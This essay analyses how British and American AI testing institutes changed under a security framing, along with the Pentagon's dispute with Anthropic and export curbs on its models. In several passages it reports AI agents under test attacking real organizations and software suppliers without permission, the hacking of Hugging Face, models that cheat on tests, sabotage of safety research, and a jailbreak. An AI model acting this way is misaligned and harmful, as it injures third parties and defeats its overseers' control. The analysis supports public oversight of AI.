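Posts on loss of control rose from 9% of the total to 21%. Posts on misuse and crime together rose by the same number, so the new security work did not displace the older concern. A few posts could reasonably be classified differently, and a blog shows what an institute chose to announce rather than where it spent its money. The institute was also growing fast, so it had room for both. Still, the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that the new name ended research on loss of control.

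No post in either year had bias as its main subject, so the government gave up a promise more than an active line of published research. That is still a real loss for anyone who had hoped the institute would take up the subject. Staff also studied political topics despite the remark about freedom of speech. In the year after the renaming, they studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and published a large study of persuasion in the journal *Science*. The persuasion study tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

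The pattern continued in 2026. In February the institute announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, with total funding of £27 million. In April it tested whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research. In September it reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than the company's earlier models had.

In August 2026 the institute also disclosed a failure in its own cyber tests, during which OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute changed its testing rules and described the incident as "a shift in the risk landscape". In October the institute published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way.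 An agency that put secrecy first would have had good reason to keep the incident quiet, although it might have come out anyway because it involved outsiders.

UK AISI has moved closer to the security services and to the prime minister. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The government's website now lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister; it used to belong to the science department. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, would become its vice-chair and also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether these moves will give the institute's warnings more weight or make them harder to publish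 when they embarrass the government.

The institute still depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in October that the government had announced plans to change legislation and create a new system for responding to AI security incidents.

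### The United States: from safety to standards

The American institute was part of President Biden's AI policy, and that made it a target. When the US Commerce Department appointed the institute's leadership team in 2024, Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of guidelines for safety and security, and of working with civil society, business and allies. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration then included the institute in its mass firings of recently hired staff and did not invite its employees to the Paris AI summit, where Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

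Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement from May that kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its duties largely the same. Within days the Commerce Department chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead, and the mandate had changed too. NIST (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. In a speech quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of AI, "we're not going to regulate it".

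The centre has since changed its name again. Its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI" but keeps the main tasks of 2025. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of dangers to national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors in foreign ones. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

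A strict reading of "demonstrable" would exclude loss of control from the mandate until the danger was close. A tester can show that a model finds flaws in software, because the flaws are there to check, but nobody can show in the same way that a future model will escape its developer's control.

CAISI's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived both the change of president and the centre's renaming. On 5 May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which gave an administration that had dismissed AI safety pre-release agreements with more companies than its predecessor had. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted that officials had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities.

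The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) counts more than 40 evaluations by June 2026 and describes all of them as published. That is doubtful, because the public reports cover far fewer models. Most of the results probably stayed with the government and the companies.

The centre's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In June the House science committee tried to make the centre more stable by approving a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish it in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by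 House Science*, 2026).

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. UK AISI published its own evaluation on 13 April and reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Officials in Washington now faced a familiar danger, since a rival with such a model could break into American banks and power stations.

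Within weeks, journalists reported that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) contrasted this with the administration's first year, which it spent dismantling its predecessor's safety work. Mythos was the most likely trigger, given the timing and an order that deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, though other models were also improving and officials may have had several motives.

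President Trump signed the order on 2 June. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's guide for clients, explains most of the procedure. A letter in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds who decides what. The procedure works like this:

1. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of how well models can attack computer systems. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
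2. A company developing a powerful model may ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days.
4. The government may choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive early access as well, so that they can repair their systems before attackers get the model.
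5. The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.
6. The company releases the model when it likes.

A bank could therefore learn that a coming model can break into its payment system and fix the flaw before the model is released, which would improve safety. But suppose the classified tests show that the flaw will take three months to fix. Officials can ask the developer to delay the release but cannot force it to under the order, which includes no licence, compulsory test or veto. Officials did have stronger powers under other laws, and they imposed export controls on AI by letter the same month.

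The order also left CAISI with its company agreements and its mandate for unclassified evaluations, but gave three other agencies control of the tests used to decide which models mattered. In practice, authority was spread even more widely. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing.

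### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model evaluations while the order took effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story and described a White House fight over who should review models and how much the public should see. The Standing named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials involved. The White House has not published any instruction to pause the reports.

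Later events support the report but also show that the pause was partial. On 30 June Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking that publication resume. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, which anyone can download. CAISI judged it probably the most capable model of its kind at release and found that its safeguards allowed it to help with cyberattacks. The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 followed six days later.

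The centre still publishes some research, so the Associated Press's November report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. NIST now lists a CAISSI draft on measuring how much AI helps someone carry out a task, open for comment until February 2027, and a guide to handling incidents during training and testing. In October Scale AI released a chemistry test that it developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and Scale ran the 600 questions on about 30 frontier models. The models often answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

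NIST's recent AI news lists no assessments of new American models. The Kimi K3 report compares that model with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but does not name them in its text. This evidence suggests that the pause still holds for American models, and that it either never applied to Chinese ones or soon ended for them.

Confidentiality explains some of the difference. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model, so a report on it reveals no company's secrets, while American companies share unreleased models in confidence. But this confidentiality does not rule out publication, since the British institute published its results for Mythos Preview and, soon after, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI had also concentrated its public reports on Chinese models before June 2026, so the move away from the openness of 2024, when the American institute helped to publish results for Claude and o1,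 had begun before the order.

### The framework nobody outside may read

The order also set a deadline of 1 August for a written framework for the voluntary reviews. Officials met it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, which also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three people familiar with the discussions, that only participating companies would receive the document.

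Under the order, the framework had to cover how a company finds out whether its model qualifies, how long the government may use the model, and how officials protect trade secrets and guard against insider leaks. Journalists learned that officials and companies had also discussed open-source models. It remained unclear who the "trusted partners" would be and whether they could include allied governments.

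CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the document was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act, and within days it received 132 pages. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that only a very small part had been released. A company that missed the August briefing may therefore have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms it can't read.

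The executive's control over the centre has since grown. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that politics might now influence findings on cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

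### The five checks

| Check | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Bias dropped, crime added, research on loss of control expanded | Narrowed to "demonstrable" security risks, with rivalry against foreign AI added |
| Strength | Voluntary before and after, though companies repair some of the faults it finds | Voluntary before and after, but with more companies taking part |
| Priority | No public case of testers asking for a delay that would cost growth | No such case, but a mandate to resist regulation abroad |
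| Independence | Criticizes the models of companies it relies on, with no comparable criticism of its own government | Two directors gone within four months and a growing White House role |
| Openness | Publishes results for American models and its own failures | Publishes guidance and results for Chinese models, but apparently none for new American ones |

By these checks, CAISI has lost some of its substance, while AISI has so far kept most of it. The evidence is weakest on priority, because neither institute has publicly asked for a launch to be stopped. Companies may have privately delayed launches after a bad test result, but only they and the testers would know.

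The predictions about securitization also fared differently in the United States and Britain. American officials now settle more questions through unpublished criteria and private agreements, and they look harder for faults in foreign models. In Britain, the new crime team fits the prediction that securitized institutes look for adversaries, but the growth in work on loss of control contradicts it.

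### Why the two institutes diverged

Both governments adopted the security label within months of each other, so the label alone cannot explain the difference. CAISI also published evaluations for a year after it was renamed. The reported pause came a week after the order put other agencies in charge of classified testing, which suggests that the chain of command matters more than the name.

Politics explains why the chain of command changed in one country and not the other. A Conservative government founded the British institute and a Labour one kept it, so it faced little opposition in parliament. The American institute was a project of the previous president, and its staff had to show a hostile administration that they could serve its own priorities, national security and competition with China.

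Money and staff probably also helped AISI keep its safety work. Philip Selznick's history of the Tennessee Valley Authority described how outside allies changed an agency's purpose, but committed staff can help preserve it. Before its renaming, AISI had already hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who cared about loss of control, and its budget let it add a crime team without closing the team those researchers worked on. CAISI had $10 million and four heads in a year, and had to choose between new and existing work.

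The two countries also have different interests at stake. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so a critical report from the US government damages firms that the administration wants to win. Britain has less to lose from such a report, and since it cannot order those firms to do anything, publishing is one of its few ways to influence them. If this is the main reason, other countries without frontier companies should be able to copy Britain's approach, while the United States would find it hard to do so even under a friendlier president. Two cases are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

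### The case for secrecy

Testers are right to keep dangerous methods and unrepaired flaws out of public reports. Test questions need protection too, because models can learn them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need tests no model has seen before, or the results can't be trusted. Hiding the threshold for a covered model may also be justified, since a company could otherwise train a model to score just below it.

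These arguments justify keeping methods, questions and unrepaired flaws secret. They are weaker grounds for withholding overall results, since AISI's reports on Mythos and Kimi K3 described how far the models got without showing anyone how to do it. The arguments are weakest for withholding the framework, most of which presumably concerns access, confidentiality and the handling of trade secrets. Some details of how officials guard unreleased models should stay private, but the framework could be published with those parts removed.

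Senator Budd, a Republican who shares the White House's aims, makes the same case in his letter. He praised the NSA's expertise and warned of theft by foreign states, but argued that published evaluations help American companies and researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. Security and competitiveness can therefore be reasons to publish, though the White House chose secrecy.

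### The case that security saved testing

Those who defend tying AI safety to national security have a good answer to these criticisms. In February 2025 the American institute was on a list for staff cuts, under a government that considered safety a distraction. Fifteen months later the same government was signing up more companies and building a system for early access to their models. A model with strong cyber capabilities brought about this change after appeals to safety alone had failed. If the alternative to a secretive testing body was none at all, the tie to national security was worth accepting, even for people who mainly fear loss of control, because it kept testers in government.

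The alternative may not have been so stark. The 2024 agreements continued through the administration's most hostile year, and the draft name of May 2025 suggests that some officials were content to keep both the word "safety" and the duties. Mythos would have alarmed the White House whatever advocates had called their cause. The security framing probably determined which agency responded, and the NSA was an obvious choice for a problem that officials understood as hacking.

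The bargain also left out the risk of models acting on their own initiative, which became harder to ignore that summer, when AI agents under test broke into real organizations' systems without being told to. A process designed to measure what a model can do for an attacker might miss this behaviour. CAISI's staff knew of the risk. They had written about models that cheat on tests, and their guide to incidents during training and testing, issued under the centre's newest name, covers part of the same problem. But companies can ignore this guidance, and the classified tests that the order created still concern cyber capability.

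## Do security agencies want what AI safety advocates want?

The NSA, which helps set the classified tests for American AI models, both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software worries the staff who defend networks and interests those who attack them, though both have reason to keep it from rival states. AI safety advocates also worry about such a model, but an agency that wants to use it may resist limits on it, and one that fears falling behind may want to deploy it before testing is finished.

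Security agencies and AI safety advocates have a lot in common. In *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, Davutoğlu notes that companies speak of alignment and guardrails while federal institutions speak of reliability and resistance to attack, and that these aims overlap. Neither side wants software that ignores its instructions. They are more likely to disagree about which instructions the software, or the company behind it, may refuse.

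### What practitioners think

The best evidence on officials' views comes from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the work. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions. Of these, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service, and nearly half of that group had served in the Defense Department.

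The researchers asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. But the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, perhaps because people understood the question differently. "Outside human control" could mean an agent that escapes from a test for an afternoon or a system that nobody can ever switch off. Respondents thought the worst outcomes were less likely. About a quarter saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

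Of the 56 survey respondents who gave concrete answers about both the risk of catastrophe and the level of risk they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level. About 25 put it in a higher range than their own limit, nine in the same range and 22 in a lower one. The 61% is therefore about 34 people, fewer than a third of the whole sample, although the foreword describes them as a majority of respondents.

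Practitioners worried most about misuse by adversaries, which 72% placed among their top three threats, while 39% included humans gradually ceding control to AI. Only 2% thought AI offered the armed forces no significant opportunity. Between speed and safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

Support for fixed limits was strong but uneven. Almost all respondents (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 67% would rule out autonomous cyber operations. Support fell to 56% for banning lethal autonomy without human authorization and 52% for banning AI in mass surveillance.

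The respondents were not a random sample of the security establishment. The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, which probably favoured those already worried about AI. However, the survey closed on 15 July 2026, and *Safety Takes a Back Seat* quotes the lead author as saying that the summer's loss-of-control incidents came afterwards and would have influenced the answers. The survey shows that concern about loss of control is respectable among security professionals, but not how common it is.

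The Pentagon's official policy leaned much further towards speed. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department declared that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a June memorandum, the president told the department to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to bring frontier models into use faster. The gap may be partly due to who answered the survey, since former officials and outside experts don't have to deliver new weapons on time. But respondents also complained that the government had no independent capacity to test AI systems and no process for acting on a warning sign, so officials who are seriously worried about loss of control may be unable to act on that worry.

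### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The two corresponding limits in IST's survey drew the least support, though a majority backed both.

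Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

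The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced a break with the company. Hegseth signed a formal determination that Claude posed a supply chain risk on 3 March, so accounts differ on the month of the designation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the products within 180 days.

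Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a memorandum. Anthropic would not allow all lawful uses of its model, and it could change the model's guardrails and weights. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding.

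Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The results so far conflict.

| | Designation under the defence procurement law (section 3252) | Designation under the 2018 supply chain security law (section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | Suspended on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
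| Main ruling | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Position in late 2026 | No longer in force, but open to appeal | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing by the full court |

In March, the California court found in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that the Pentagon had ignored safeguards Congress required, including a duty to consider less intrusive measures. By August the government had submitted the evidence for its actions, and the court called the record "slim."

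The Washington court ruled on a broader law. Its majority held that a supplier creates a risk if it can "manipulate" a product to prevent it from functioning, whatever the supplier's motives. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions for ever. They also rejected the claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its views on AI safety, holding that it excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception rather than a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still going on in November.

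The Pentagon's concern was reasonable. A commander who relies on software in combat needs to know that it will work, and many people would rather have an elected government than a company decide how to fight a war. But the department could have stopped buying Claude through ordinary procurement. Instead, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out, it invoked a rarely used security statute. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon had also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. The dispute was therefore mostly about who had the right to decide how Claude could be used.

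The published reasons for the supply-risk label don't suggest that Claude was more dangerous than its competitors. At the hearing in May, two judges came close to making a safety argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one called the technology "a fundamental black box" and the other worried that the model was unpredictable. Both descriptions fit every frontier model, and within weeks the White House was telling the Pentagon to adopt more of these models.

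The Pentagon treated a supplier's possible power to stop its software as a threat to national security, which is awkward for advocates who want developers to be able to halt a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep that ability. The Act and the Pentagon's view are compatible if the government wants to control the halt power itself, because a state can want that power to exist without wanting anyone to use it on the state's own systems.

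The ruling may also discourage other companies from setting limits. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision made contractors' position less certain. Congress could remove the problem by writing limits into law, and members introduced several bills to do so. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions, the limit that hardly anyone in IST's survey opposed. The committee left out a proposal to bar AI from nuclear targeting.

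### The export restriction of 12 June

Three months after the Pentagon's designation, another department acted against Anthropic, this time over a reported danger. Fable 5 was the company's new public model, and Mythos 5 was a less restricted version for selected organizations. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a roughly 24-hour scramble. Security researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor that also builds its own models, reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it.

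On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreign citizens on its own staff. The company concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on the "deemed export" rules, under which giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can count as sending it abroad. It is unsettled whether the rules cover a chatbot. Rasser cites a *Harvard Law Review* analysis noting that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. The government could reply that a foreign spy who can use the model gains much of what a copy would provide. On 23 June Legion LegalTech,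 an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit against the restriction, arguing that it exceeded any authority Congress had granted. Fable 5 returned a week later, which removed much of the practical reason for the suit but left the legal question open.

If the jailbreak worked as reported, officials had good reason to hurry, because a model that helps people hack hospitals can do a lot of damage during a legal dispute. But the published facts do not show how serious the flaw was. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and Rasser could not establish whether anyone outside Amazon had validated the finding.

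The remedy was also a poor fit for the danger, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. Lutnick's letter restricted users by nationality, since export law is designed to keep technology from foreigners. It would have cut off a British hospital looking for flaws in its own software, while a criminal in Ohio kept access. That gap closed only because Anthropic decided to shut the models down completely.

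The timing suggests that officials improvised. Ten days earlier, the president had signed the order setting up classified testing of frontier models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that this process could not yet have been running and that the order gave the Commerce Department only a consultative role in it. Some observers suspected that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic had influenced the decision. The administration's allies denied this, and the reported jailbreak is enough to explain the decision on its own.

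### Do security powers follow evidence of danger?

The Pentagon acted on a refusal, while the Commerce Department acted on a reported danger without releasing the evidence. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was much stronger public evidence of danger than a reported jailbreak. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list official responses to the hack, including a House subcommittee's request for a briefing and state attorneys general telling OpenAI to preserve its records, but they mention no federal order to withdraw a model.

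This difference may have an innocent explanation. Export controls restrict who may use a model, which does little when the model causes trouble during its developer's tests. But that is also a reason to doubt that existing security powers will protect people from loss of control. The government created these powers to keep technology away from enemies and to secure its own supplies.

The powers do well on strength, one of the five checks. Lutnick's letter led to the withdrawal of two frontier models within hours, which neither AISI nor CAISI has the authority to bring about. The powers were narrow in scope, covering foreign users and military suppliers but not models that act on their own. The Pentagon dispute was a public conflict over priority, which the institutes' records lacked. In it, the department's wish for unrestricted use prevailed over a company's limits on weapons and surveillance.

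Neither episode involved much independent judgment. The Pentagon judged a dispute in which it was a party, and the Commerce Department apparently relied on a company with its own interests in the market. Most of the disclosure came about through people outside the executive branch. Journalists obtained the contents of Lutnick's letter, and Anthropic's lawsuit forced the Pentagon to hand over its reasons. The courts were therefore a real check on these powers, though in Washington they deferred to the Pentagon on the main question.

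### Has talk of an arms race lowered military standards?

Before either episode, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI safety was weakening national security from within. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. They say AI companies and safety groups have used an arms race with China and "speculative" existential risks to justify putting AI into military use before it meets the standards required of other dangerous technologies.

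Those standards start with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then on nuclear power, proposed in effect that a reactor should expose people to no more danger than everyday life, with an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought engineers should estimate the risk and society should decide whether to accept it. Engineers can then turn the limit into a requirement for each part of a system. The strictest level in common use allows an emergency system to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

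The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular job in a particular setting. Aircraft certification is similar, in that regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements rather than certifying an aircraft as safe in general.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and removed their content. A developer's safety case may claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining the catastrophe or giving a probability. Red-teaming once meant a staged attack on an organization's defences, but in AI it usually means looking for harmful answers. Neither shows whether a model can translate an intercepted phone call accurately enough to help choose a target. They fear that a military buyer will recognize the terms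 and assume that the product has passed the tests the buyer already knows. Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They write that it tested general capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods, and that it ended with a new unit for rapid experimentation.

Showing that AI safety lowered military standards would require evidence that the standards fell and that arguments about AI risk were the cause. The evidence that they fell is suggestive. MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's main standard for system safety, still tells engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and to minimize the rest. Khlaaf and Myers West show that the Pentagon went around such standards for AI, but not that it repealed them. The January 2026 strategy, written after their paper, supports them here by openly accepting more risk in exchange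 for speed. Its wording also fits their complaint about vocabulary. "Imperfect alignment" has no agreed measure, so a strategy that accepts it is much easier to sign than one that accepts a stated error rate, such as one wrong target in every hundred.

Khlaaf and Myers West are convincing when they blame the arms race, but less so when they blame talk of existential risk. The officials who pushed hardest for speed, such as Vice President Vance, mostly dismissed catastrophic AI risk. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that vague talk of alignment made safety easy to mock, which is plausible but hard to test. The Pentagon dispute does not fit their account well either, since the department pressed for fewer limits and Anthropic, a company known for warning about AI catastrophe, refused. They could fairly respond that Anthropic had helped create the problem by supplying a general-purpose model to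 the armed forces.

Khlaaf and Myers West's description of autonomous AI behaviour as speculative has been outdated since models under test broke into real systems in the summer of 2026. A traditional hazard analysis begins by listing the ways a system can fail, and that list should now include autonomous behaviour. Capability tests help find such hazards, as Khlaaf and Myers West partly concede. Their more lasting point is that finding a hazard does not settle how often people should have to tolerate it.

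### What military engineers can offer

The paper's criticism contains a good argument for tying AI safety to defence. If military safety engineering is as strong as Khlaaf and Myers West believe, AI developers could learn from it. Armed forces test equipment through simulations, war games and live exercises, keep testing it after it enters service, and name the people responsible for managing each risk. Few AI companies could document comparable testing and accountability for a chatbot.

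Security agencies also have classified knowledge that some tests of AI models require. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, a tester has to know how to build one. A civilian institute cannot easily hire people with that knowledge or let them publish. The NSA knows which attacks foreign governments already use, so it can tell whether a model adds anything new. A civilian tester without that knowledge might raise the alarm over a known attack or miss a serious advance.

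The expertise helps only if someone uses it and can act on the results. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three bodies in charge of the new classified tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons plants had plenty of expertise but no outside regulator to act on it.

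Military methods also address a narrower problem than the one that concerns many AI safety advocates. An engineer can test whether a model is reliable enough to sort satellite images because the task, the setting and the consequences of a mistake are known. A frontier model still in training has no fixed task, and the danger may come from something its developer never intended it to do. The Pentagon could apply its standards strictly to every system it buys without examining the laboratories where new models are learning to act on their own.

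## What happens when AI safety is presented as good for growth?

Advocates who distrust security agencies can instead argue to finance and business ministries that safe AI sells better than unsafe AI. This argument has the same form as ecological modernization, the claim that protecting the environment can be good for growth. Both appeal to governments because nobody seems to have to give anything up.

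### The case that safety pays

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads X-rays. A reliable product would be worth £100,000 a year to it and an unreliable one only £20,000, because doctors would have to recheck the results. The hospital cannot tell the two apart but knows that half the products on sale are unreliable, so it will pay at most the average, £60,000. If a reliable product costs £70,000 a year to supply, its maker cannot cover its costs and leaves the market. If a trustworthy test costing £10,000 can show that the product is reliable, the maker spends £80,000 and the hospital will pay up to £100,000, so both can gain. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of market failure in 1970, using the example of used cars.

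Accidents give companies another reason to care about safety. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Cruise's competitor Waymo, which had no comparable accident, kept expanding.

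Testing can also become an industry. A country that develops good tests early can sell them abroad, as German firms once sold sulphur filters. The testing companies then profit from the rules that require testing, so they have a reason to defend those rules even after politicians lose interest.

European officials have adopted much of this argument. When enforcement of the EU's AI Act began in August 2026, the European Commission presented the law as giving people and businesses greater confidence in AI (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

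### Does trust speed adoption?

There is fairly good evidence that certificates influence individual choices. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in 2023 and found that a label certifying an AI system as trustworthy made them more willing to use it, especially when the stakes were high. But the participants were judging imaginary systems, and their answers had no consequences for them.

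In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that restaurants with an A then earned about 6% more, and that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues later reanalysed the hospital data and attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. If both the revenue finding and the reanalysis are right, a certificate can attract customers without making them safer.

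Regulation as a whole has a less encouraging record. When Yong Suk Lee and colleagues gave more than a thousand American managers information about possible AI rules, the managers paid more attention to safety and ethics but planned to use less AI. The EU's data protection law of 2018 was supposed to build trust in the digital economy, yet Rebecca Janßen and colleagues linked it to the disappearance of about a third of the apps in Google's store. Some of those apps were probably not worth keeping, but launches of new apps also fell by half.

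Lack of trust may not be what holds back adoption. A 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that two-thirds used AI regularly, while fewer than half were willing to trust it. In the countries also surveyed before ChatGPT's release, use had gone up and trust had gone down. People use tools they distrust when they are cheap and helpful. Trust probably matters more to hospitals and banks, which have to answer for mistakes.

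### The market for assurance

AI assurance means checking whether an AI system meets a standard and reporting the result. In 2024 the British government estimated that 524 firms in the country sold this service, adding about £1 billion a year to the economy, though only 84 of them specialized in it. The government thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if it removed obstacles such as the lack of agreed standards.

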